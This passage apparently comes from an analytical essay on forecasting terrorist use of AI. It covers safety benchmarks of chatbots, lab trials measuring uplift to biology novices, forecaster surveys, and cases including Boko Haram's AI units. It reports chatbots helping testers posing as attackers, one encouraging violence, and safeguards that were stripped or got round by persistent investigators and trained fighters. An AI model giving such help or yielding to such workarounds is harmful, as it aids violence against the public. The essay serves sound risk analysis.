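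The figure of a third is an average over an unusual collection of models. Twenty-three of the 27 were open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and a little-used model counted as much as a popular one. The sample also included two models that someone had stripped of their safeguards, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of questions, leaving out those two would lower the share of usable answers from 33% to about 28%. The wording of the requests mattered more. With the technical content unchanged, compliance varied from 17% to 42% depending on how the testers worded the request, so a different mix of wordings would have changed the overall figure.

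Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it asked each question only once, in English, and covered 26 of its 151 categories of misuse. That may be true of how much information persistent users could extract. But harm also depends on whether anyone can use the information, so the results don't establish a minimum level of harm.

In October 2026 the same organisation announced that three in five models had failed its safety test. This does not in itself show a sharp deterioration since July, because the October figure is a share of *models* and the July figure is a share of *responses*. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

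That is a very strict standard when testers send each model hundreds of requests. If a model had a 1-in-200 chance of fully answering each request about mass-casualty subjects, the chance of at least one complete answer in 200 such requests would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The rule is defensible because one good answer may be all an attacker needs, but a model that fails it may still refuse nearly every request.

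The sample had also grown to more than 130 models, and The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) notes that the stripped ones failed every test. The failure rate therefore depends on how many stripped models the testers include. In a hypothetical sample where 50 of 100 ordinary models failed, adding 30 stripped ones would raise the rate from 50% to 62% without any ordinary model becoming less safe.

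Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 97 before somebody removed its safeguards and about 3 afterwards. A company's test of the model it releases therefore can't show how altered copies will behave. However, the researchers found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models they had tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. The altered copies are a reason to expect that refusals won't stop a technically competent group, but they don't show that the group would gain much from the answers.

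The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in late 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

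Some of this help was information that a search engine could probably have found, such as the maps of a high school campus that ChatGPT provided. Character.AI went further and encouraged violence in seven cases, which a search engine wouldn't do. The record of the Islamic State's remote coaches suggests that reassurance can keep a wavering attacker going. But these researchers were only pretending to consider violence, so their test couldn't show whether a chatbot's encouragement would have changed a real user's mind. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that small nudges add up over a long conversation. That is plausible, but its benchmark asked single questions with no follow-up, so it doesn't test this claim.

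The results for Claude show how much a test can depend on the tester's persistence. Claude was among the safest models in both the CCDH tests and the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark, yet GAO obtained a feasible plan from it and from each of the other three models it tested. GAO may have used a different version, but the more obvious explanation is that its investigators worked for hours to get past refusals. A refusal rate is therefore better evidence of how a model responds to an impulsive user who asks once and gives up than to a patient one.

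### Whether novices do better on written and computer tasks

To test whether AI's answers help people, Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of difficult biology problems. One group of ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the ordinary internet. A second group of 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person in the second group to have AI or not, and most did only one task.

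AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. That is a large gain, although novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. Several of the tests gave credit only to people who picked out every correct statement from a list.

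The gain varied from task to task, as these average scores show.

| Task | Novices with the internet | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Knowledge of human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task about DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | No expert score |
| A long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | No expert score |

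Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but this doesn't make them experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues said they aimed to give novices ample time. Experts also know many things that multiple-choice questions don't cover, such as what a failed experiment looks like.

For the task in the last row of the table, the researchers gave everybody the published paper that the problem was based on, and AI made no significant difference. They suggest that people with the paper had to read it rather than search for information. If that is right, AI helps most when a person doesn't know where to look, and a plotter who already has a good manual would gain less from it. But this is only one task, and the result is unreliable because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally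 left out part of the instructions.

AI working alone often did better than novices using it. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices seem to have ignored good answers or not known how to ask for them. The gain from AI therefore depends on the user as well as the model, and it could grow even if the models didn't improve, as people learned to use them better. It could also grow if AI agents did more of the work and the user's judgment mattered less.

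Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This figure is weaker than it sounds because it comes from what people happened to mention in free-text responses, and some may have met refusals without reporting them. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which most plotters presumably lack. And the participants were answering exam questions about biology, which safeguards may be much less likely to block than a request for a weapon.

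Finally, both groups were overconfident. When novices with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without it. AI made their certainty somewhat more reliable, but it also made them more confident overall. A confident mistake that would lose a mark in an exam could waste months in a plot or injure the plotter.

### Whether novices do better in a laboratory

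Hong and colleagues' trial for Active Site, a non-profit, comes closer to measuring real harm because participants had to make something. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research and not known to cause disease. The main outcome was success at all three. The researchers stated the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them.

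The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Two funders had seats on the advisory board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

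The completion rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it represent only four and five people, out of 153 in the trial. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

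A forecaster can work out roughly how weak this evidence is. If AI made no difference, nine successes would split into four with AI and five without it about 25% of the time. If AI doubled the odds of success, that split would occur about 11% of the time. The result is therefore about 0.4 times as likely if AI doubled the odds as if it made no difference. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 30%, a noticeable change that still leaves a doubling possible.

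Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped. People with AI did better at four of the five individual tasks (the core three and two others). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner, which was statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap in success rates was larger, at 79.7% to 62.5%.

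Because few participants completed the tasks, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. Under the model, there was a 95% probability that the true value lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. A 1.42-fold increase would raise a novice's chance of success from 20% to about 28%. This estimate is the trial's most useful number for a forecast, but it deserves less trust than one from a planned analysis because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded.

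They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of these, and the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI seemed to help novices get started and get further, though it didn't help more of them finish. Eight weeks is too short to tell whether some of the extra people who got further would have finished with another few months, or whether they would all have got stuck at the same hard step.

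The trial gives no support for the idea that modest gains on individual tasks automatically build up into a large one. In the model, AI raised the estimated chance of success at each task by a factor of 1.42, but raised the chance of completing the three core tasks by a factor of only 1.32. Multiplying the gain across three tasks would give 1.42³, or about 2.9. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the tasks weren't independent, since people had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce the virus.

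The participants' behaviour helps explain why AI added so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Those who used AI more were no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

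Hong and colleagues left out much of what a real attacker would face, and the omissions bias the result in different directions. Their volunteers had a stocked laboratory and didn't need to buy supplies, hide from the police or turn their work into a weapon. The success rates are therefore too high as a guide to what attackers could achieve, and the trial couldn't detect any help AI might give with those tasks. On the other hand, an attacker, unlike the volunteers, could use AI at home, ask friends and take longer than eight weeks. About half the volunteers studied biological subjects, so not all of them were complete beginners.

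The age of the models is another limitation. The trial began with those available in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and was mostly over before GPT-5 came out that August. Better models may well have stopped making mistakes like the wrong DNA sequences, but difficulties with handling cells would take longer to go away. The 1.42 figure therefore applies to AI as it was in mid-2025, and anyone who uses it to make a forecast about 2027 also has to judge how much the improvement in models since then would improve a novice's lab work.

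### How well forecasters predicted the trial

The trial also offers a rare chance to score predictions about uplift. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks before the trial's results came out. The group included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

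| Source of estimate | Success with the internet | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups. So the virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the ranking is uncertain, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

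The Brier score doesn't directly apply to these forecasts because they predicted a percentage, not whether an event would happen. But we can calculate how likely the results would be if a forecast were exactly right. If the true success rate without AI were 12%, as forecast, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time, so that forecast was somewhat high but not clearly wrong. If the true rate with AI were 27%, as forecast, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed about one time in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

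The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with AI, but they may not have been wrong about how much it would help. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval. Part of their mistake was underestimating how hard laboratory work is for everybody. Weimann made the same error in 2006, when he mistook a large online library for a university.

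Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. This included laboratory accidents, so the risk from terrorism alone should be lower. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters took part again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

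A modest reduction seems reasonable, because nine completions can prove little and the trial concerned only one of the obstacles to an outbreak. The difference between 0.3% and 0.2% also looks small beside the spread of the original estimates, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but forecasters had by then seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved closer to the others' estimates.

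The forecasters said in advance how future results would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold rise in laboratory success to only roughly double the risk. That makes sense if most people who could make a pathogen would never want to, and if anyone who made one would still have to release it effectively.

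The forecasters didn't expect such a large gain soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. They had overestimated the first result by a factor of five and may have overcorrected. A forecast of 7% implies that a year's progress in AI would help fewer than two more novices in every hundred succeed, even though the 2025 volunteers with AI were already getting further through most of the steps.

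In an earlier survey by the same institute, published in 2025, experts reacted much more strongly to the prospect of better AI. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, but said it would rise to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks. One benchmark was matching a team of top virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most of the experts didn't expect this before 2030, but testing for the survey found that a model had already done it by spring 2025.

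By their own reasoning, those experts should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. Yet the median starting estimate in the later survey, taken after AI had passed the virology test, was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different samples and slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it suggests that people find an AI achievement less alarming once it has happened, or decide afterwards that the test mattered less than they had thought. The laboratory trial gives some support to the second reaction, since strong scores on written tests hadn't led to many more successes in the lab.

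The surveyed experts expected AI to pass written tests much later than it did and to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. A forecaster who corrects for only one of these errors will overestimate or underestimate the threat.

### Help for experts

Both the computer study and the laboratory trial tested novices, and some critics think this is the wrong group. Experts can recognise bad answers and ask better questions, so they may get more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their novices gained so little, and other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers. History provides another argument for testing experts, since the FBI traced the 2001 anthrax letters to an Army scientist, and no novice has done anything comparable with a biological weapon.

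Whether experts matter more depends on how many people in each group want to attack, how likely they are to succeed without AI, and how much AI improves their chances. In an invented example, 1,000 novices want to attack, each with a 0.01% chance of success, and AI multiplies that chance by 1.4. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 1,000 × 0.004%, or 0.04. If five experts want to attack, each with a 5% chance of success, and AI helps them by the same factor, the expected number rises by 5 × 2%, or 0.1. In this example, AI adds more danger by helping the five experts than by helping the 1,000 novices.

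But experts already know much of what a chatbot could tell them. If AI multiplied their chances by only 1.1, they would add 5 × 0.5%, or 0.025, which is less than the novices add. The argument therefore depends on how much AI helps trained people with laboratory work, which neither study of novices measured. A trial with graduate students or laboratory technicians would be more informative than another with novices, and would probably produce enough successes to measure an effect properly.

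The tests neglect people between novice and expert, who are the more relevant users for most terrorism. Few plotters are virologists and few use biological weapons, but some have made things before, or belong to a group in which one member has. Zhang and colleagues found signs that AI helped their novices more by correcting serious errors than by explaining the subject. Such help would be most useful to a person who can already do nearly all of the work but keeps failing at one point. Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone from the beginning, so their situation resembles that of a lone attacker much more than that of an organised group, whose members could divide the tasks and check a chatbot's advice against their own experience.

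## How terrorists have used AI so far

Experiments that measure what volunteers can do with AI don't show what terrorists ask it for. The evidence on individuals comes from police and court reports, and the evidence on organised groups comes mainly from one set of interviews in Nigeria. By 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT came out, researchers were already guessing how terrorists would use AI.

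### What the 2018 forecasts got right

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), 26 specialists in AI and security warned that rogue states, criminals and terrorists could soon misuse AI. According to a University of Cambridge summary, the attacks they expected included automated hacking, imitation of a person's voice, crashes of whole fleets of self-driving vehicles, and commercial drones that home in on a face.

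Accounts differ on the report's deadline. Carrier Management (2018), an insurance trade publication, wrote that it covered plausible developments within five years. Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) said the report forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade. The fair test is to check the predictions of specific attacks in February 2023 and the prediction of general growth in February 2028.

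Daveed Gartenstein-Ross published a shorter list the same year in *Terrorists Are Going to Use Artificial Intelligence*, the article in which he admitted that he had dismissed terrorist drones. He phrased most of his ideas as questions, so they can't be scored for accuracy. His one firm claim was that terrorists look for ways to adapt any consumer technology once it is widely available, and that AI would "almost certainly" fit this pattern.

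| Possible use | Who raised it | Known terrorist use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated hacking | Brundage and colleagues | No destructive attack that anyone can confidently attribute to terrorists |
| Imitating a person's voice | Brundage and colleagues | None known in an attack |
| Crashing self-driving vehicles or using them as bombs | Both | None known |
| Drones that recognise a face | Both | None known |
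| Persuasive messages tailored to each reader | Brundage and colleagues | No good evidence |
| Mapping who holds power in a town | Gartenstein-Ross | None known |
| Recruiting with chatbots | Gartenstein-Ross | Automated accounts, many of which follow fixed rules and use no AI |

After five years, the 2018 report had proved a false alarm about terrorists but a better forecast about criminals. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that organised criminals had taken up generative AI much faster than terrorists had, with clear results in fraud, faked images and hacking. The 2018 report had warned about all malicious users together, so someone who counted the criminal cases could fairly call parts of it correct.

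According to DW, researchers believe that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali and neighbouring countries, used AI to help modify its drones. But Broekaert and Clarke explain that the researchers inferred this from what the drones could do, and they say the claim needs more evidence.

Gartenstein-Ross's claim came true after about five years. Islamic State supporters began experimenting with generative AI in or around 2023, mostly to make propaganda. Even in propaganda, the effect has been small. In 2024 supporters of the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan used an AI-generated newsreader to announce attacks, but Wells notes that this never became an established method. He also cites an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities on X, in which only about 2% of posts in early 2025 featured AI-generated content.

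The forecasters largely failed to predict that plotters would ask chatbots ordinary questions, the use of AI that now worries police most. Brundage and colleagues did expect AI to give unskilled people abilities that used to take skill, but they had in mind machines such as self-aiming rifles. Gormley had made a similar mistake about drones. He expected terrorists to use converted missiles and kit aeroplanes, but the breakthrough came from toys.

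In an early case, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. A court convicted him of treason rather than a terrorist offence, so a count of terrorism cases could easily omit his. The chatbot's role resembled the reassurance that remote coaches gave their recruits more than the instructions in a bomb manual.

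### Lone attackers and small cells

The ICCT dataset, published in October 2026, is the most useful recent collection of cases. Its researchers looked for plots in Europe and North America whose planners used AI to prepare, and left out people who used it only for propaganda. They found at least eleven since the start of 2025 and analysed twelve violent plots in all. With only twelve plots, one more or less changes any percentage by about eight points.

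A case can enter such a dataset only if somebody has said publicly that the plotter used AI, and sometimes very little else is known. ICCT begins with a teenager whom Canadian police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police alleged that he had used AI in the "potential planning" but gave few details. Because every plot in the dataset involved AI, it can't show whether plotters who use AI succeed more often than those who don't.

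Another database gives a better idea of what terrorists ask AI for. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) sorts the uses found that year into three kinds: learning about subjects ranging from avoiding detection to explosives, making pictures of the planned attack, and refining plans in conversation. Plotters could have done most of the learning with a search engine. Pictures may help someone rehearse an attack or stay excited about it, though nobody has measured that. Of the three uses, conversation is the hardest to replace with a manual.

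These are six of the better-known cases involving individuals.

| Date | Place | Reported use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Las Vegas | Planning an explosion | The man killed himself and his vehicle blew up |
| April 2025 | Vienna | Questions about explosives, violent fantasies | Arrested; investigators found no imminent plot |
| May 2025 | Palm Springs, California | Research on explosives | The bomber died and four people were injured |
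| May 2025 | Pirkkala, Finland | Writing a manifesto and preparing | A 16-year-old stabbed three fellow pupils |
| June 2025 | New York | Help in making a device, by his own account | Arrested for throwing it onto subway tracks |
| August 2026 | Montreal | Possible planning of a school attack | Arrested |

Four of the six people got as far as some kind of attack, and none of them killed anyone else. Four in six isn't a success rate, because investigators search an attacker's devices thoroughly after an explosion and tell the public what they find, while a plot that police stop early may never make the news.

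Wells examined the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases in September 2025 and concluded that AI had given none of the three attackers anything that was hard to get another way. He also doubted whether at least two of them were terrorists. The Palm Springs bomber had help from a person as well as a chatbot. Prosecutors said that another man had sent him materials and spent time at his home experimenting with explosives. Kenney would have expected this combination, and it gives little reason to credit the chatbot with the result.

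The Vienna case shows how a plotter's use of AI can leave evidence against him. Investigators found the 18-year-old's conversations with ChatGPT, which recorded his fantasies and questions. Such a record prevents an attack only if somebody acts on it in time. Before the 2026 mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations but, in Broekaert and Clarke's judgment, failed to respond properly. The FBI had likewise failed to respond properly to Nidal Hasan's emails before the Fort Hood shooting.

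### The Delhi bombing

On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people. Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). The attack is one of the deadliest so far in which the attackers reportedly used a chatbot to prepare.

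To show that ChatGPT helped the cell, an investigator would also need to know what it told the members, whether they built the bomb that way, and what they would have done without it. According to Indian police, the cell included several doctors and had collected a very large stock of material for explosives, much of which officers seized shortly before the blast. People with that much education, money and time could probably have found technical information elsewhere.

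The two men who tried to bomb London and Glasgow in 2007, a doctor and an engineer, also did research online, but their bombs failed. The Delhi cell had far more material, so better technology may not explain the different outcome. Some Indian officials also suspected that the Delhi bomb went off early, while the police were closing in. The case counts as use before a deadly attack, but the evidence doesn't show whether it reached the fourth level, a gain over the alternative.

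Delhi is also outside the regions ICCT covered, Europe and North America. Adding it to the eleven plots would combine a count for those regions with one famous case from elsewhere, and the total would have no clear meaning.

### Why the number of cases will rise anyway

More than a billion people now use AI, including some terrorists, whose use would grow each year even if it gave them no advantage. Wells predicted in 2025 that AI would turn up in more investigations for this reason, particularly because many people now ask a chatbot what they used to ask a search engine. Young people account for much of the growth in users and for many terrorism suspects. About a third of the people arrested for suspected terrorist offences in the European Union in 2025 were under 18 (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*).

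The number of publicly known AI plots is roughly:

number of plots × share of plotters who use AI × share of those cases in which the use becomes public

None of these three terms measures uplift. In a hypothetical country with 100 plots a year, 10% of plotters use AI at first and the public learns of 20% of those cases, which makes two known AI plots. A few years later, half of the plotters use AI and the public learns of 60% of the cases because police now check for chatbot records, which makes 30. The count has risen fifteenfold, although the plots are no more numerous or dangerous than before.

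Ten EU countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2025. If the people behind a third of them had used a chatbot while preparing, that would be 15 cases in one year in the EU alone. ICCT found eleven cases across two continents in nearly two years, which looks low by comparison. Either plotters use AI less than other people their age, or much of their use never becomes public. The second explanation seems more likely to typical observers of court cases, since police have little reason to announce such use.

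Total harm in the EU has not visibly increased either. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the number of attacks fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025. In 2024 attackers completed 34 of them (59%). In 2025 about half failed or were foiled, and six people died. These totals would show a dramatic change but not a modest one. If AI had a part in 15 of the 45 attacks and raised their chance of success from 50% to 60%, it would add 1.5 completed attacks, too few to distinguish from normal variation between years.

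A better test would compare plotters of similar age, in the same country and with similar targets, to see whether those who used AI got further. If that isn't possible, forecasters could compare the share of plotters who use AI, rather than the number, with the share of other people their age who do. Gill and colleagues' study of the earlier internet is a warning, because online learning spread among British terrorists without much of a rise in their number.

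### Boko Haram's AI units

The evidence on organised groups is different. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. Boko Haram is the usual name for two rival jihadist factions in north-eastern Nigeria, the Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS. The fullest summary of the study is HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

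Former members of both factions described special AI units of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use AI directly, so they passed questions to a commander or unit member, who asked a chatbot and sent back the answer. The units also maintained paid accounts with several companies, with help from contacts outside Nigeria.

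In about 2023, foreign trainers linked to the Islamic State began teaching ISWAP's commanders to use chatbots. They brought laptops, set up accounts and showed them how to phrase questions. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts. Former members said that trained users could often get around the chatbots' safeguards, though the companies say the safeguards have since improved.

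The factions used AI for everyday military problems, such as identifying captured weapons, helping to repair them, suggesting tactics and reviewing what had gone wrong after an attack. Some said its advice had made their bombs more powerful. According to ADF Magazine, neither faction has managed to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A real gain from AI seems most plausible in weapons repair. An experienced fighter with an unfamiliar captured weapon already has nearly all the skill he needs and may lack only one fact, which a chatbot can supply in seconds. Without a chatbot, he would have to find a manual in a language he reads or a comrade who knew the weapon, and neither is easy to find in a remote camp.

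The claim about tactical advice is harder to believe. One former fighter said that the group had sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, then learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Guerrilla commanders have long known the value of small units, and losing 60 men might have taught the group the same lesson. But AI may have helped get the advice accepted, since a commander who ignores his subordinates may listen to a machine he has been told is clever.

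### Jumping the trench

In one case from the study, a trench had stopped ISWAP fighters from taking a military base, and somebody had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots to Build Bombs* quotes a former commander who said they told a chatbot what motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and it gave them steps to follow.

Mechanics then altered the motorcycles, and the riders had to learn to make the jump. Ingram writes in *The Handler Was the App* that they dug practice trenches, filled them with broken glass and fire, and kept jumping until they stopped falling in. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If those 26 were everyone who tried, about 69% died, and the group later took the base.

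Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). In this case, the group had AI's advice and still lost eighteen men to trial and error. A chatbot can explain a jump, but the rider also needs tacit knowledge of how the machine handles, which he has to learn by riding it.

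The deaths don't prove the advice was bad. Jumping over burning trenches would have been dangerous with a human instructor too, and perhaps more riders would have died without the chatbot's steps. It isn't clear how much the steps added to what the film, the mechanics' own knowledge and videos of motorcycle stunts already offered. Volunteers in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

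The episode shows how differently the same advice works for a group and for an individual. ISWAP had mechanics, spare motorcycles, somewhere to dig trenches and commanders willing to continue after the first deaths. Someone working alone with the same instructions could not have survived the first serious mistake.

### How far to trust the interviews

The people Juelich interviewed included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were in a position to know, and she spoke to many of them more than once. Members of two rival factions with different trainers gave similar accounts, so they are less likely to have been repeating a shared rumour.

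The former fighters were describing events from memory, a year or more afterwards. They can't easily tell whether an attack went better because of AI, and they may credit a fashionable new tool with work that a good mechanic did. There is also no comparison with similar attacks planned without AI. According to HSToday, the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

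ASIS International quotes a bolder claim from the study, that several AI-assisted improvements together enable complex operations that no single one would. That may be true, but interviews alone can't establish it. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) goes further and describes groups "automating" their planning and decisions. But the former members described people who asked questions and then decided what to do with the answers.

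Reports also differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, but Juelich says she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026. The earlier dates are probably those of the events the interviewees described, since eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* says the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, with one source who could speak about 2025. The study therefore describes what the group did with chatbots that are now two or three years old, and gives forecasters no direct evidence about the much stronger ones available in late 2026.

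Other specialists had the opposite impression. Glazzard and colleagues cite an unpublished 2026 paper in which Thomas Hegghammer observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and suggested that they had no operational need for it. Both observations could be honest, because researchers who follow jihadists online would not see a guarded laptop in a Nigerian camp. But Juelich studied one unusually adaptable movement, and her view that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State branches is an inference.

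The records that could settle the question may exist. An AI unit's accounts would be a record made at the time, like the Islamic State's captured drone forms, and would include every question the unit asked and the date. Researchers could use them to check whether commanders who had received advice lost fewer men than those who hadn't, in the same area and months.

### What the Islamic State published

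Judging by its published guidance, the Islamic State appeared to know very little about AI. In June 2025, its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told readers of its English-language magazine that using AI was a personal religious duty. The branch soon withdrew that ruling as a mistake but left the rest of the article up. Some researchers think it withdrew the ruling because other jihadists had ridiculed it.

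Broekaert and Clarke found this article and a second one in the next issue shallow. The articles covered privacy and which chatbot to use, and their suggested uses included ideas for a modest-fashion business. Neither discussed planning an attack. Detection software classified one passage urging Muslims to adopt AI as entirely AI-generated.

Yet the former members say Islamic State trainers had by then been giving lessons in Nigeria for about two years. The magazine was for sympathisers the group had never met and couldn't supervise, while the trainers taught selected commanders in person. Stenersen found the same gap in al-Qaeda's online material, which offered plenty to read but hardly any teaching.

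Broekaert and Clarke saw supporters on an Islamic State chat server privately discuss how AI might help with explosives, drones and hacking, but they found more ideas than evidence that anyone had carried them out. Islamic State supporters often try a technology before the group officially approves it, so these conversations may be a better early sign of AI use than the magazine.

### Which of the candidate signals are present

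| Signal | Lone attackers and small cells | Boko Haram |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated buying through supply networks | No, beyond ordinary or shared subscriptions | Yes, on a small scale: laptops and paid accounts through foreign contacts |
| Dedicated units with training and a safe place to practise | No | Yes, in both factions |
| Consumer products that take over the skilled work | Partly: research and explanation, but not handling materials | Partly, for the same reason |
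| Successful use in combat | No | Yes, according to former members |
| Propaganda and manuals | Yes, mostly shallow | Yes, along with training in person |
| Demonstrations by officials or researchers | Yes, including GAO's tests | Few that resemble the group's situation |
| Statistics from an interested agency | None central to the evidence | None central to the evidence |

Purchases are weaker evidence of serious interest in AI than they were for drones. A group that orders the same aircraft parts twelve times in a day has spent real money and taken a risk, but a chatbot subscription costs about as much as a meal, and millions of people have one. DW mentions extremists who split the cost of a ChatGPT account. The dedicated units are stronger evidence, because commanders had to take capable people away from other work.

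For Boko Haram, the three signals that require the most effort (units, training and combat use) all rest on accounts from the same 27 people. If those accounts are wrong about the units, they are probably wrong about the other two, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the three as independent confirmation.

These signals also became public late. In September 2025, Wells described terrorists' adoption of AI as slow, ad hoc and experimental. That was reasonable given the evidence then public, but if the former members are right, it was already wrong about Boko Haram. He also judged that no public case showed AI giving terrorists something they would have struggled to get elsewhere, which is harder to overturn. The repair of captured weapons is the strongest possible counterexample so far, but nobody has yet compared it with what the group's own armourers could do without AI.

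## Making a forecast for AI, with a worked example

Two questions about terrorism and AI in 2027 sound alike but have almost opposite answers:

1. Will at least one new terrorist plot in Europe or North America involve generative AI?
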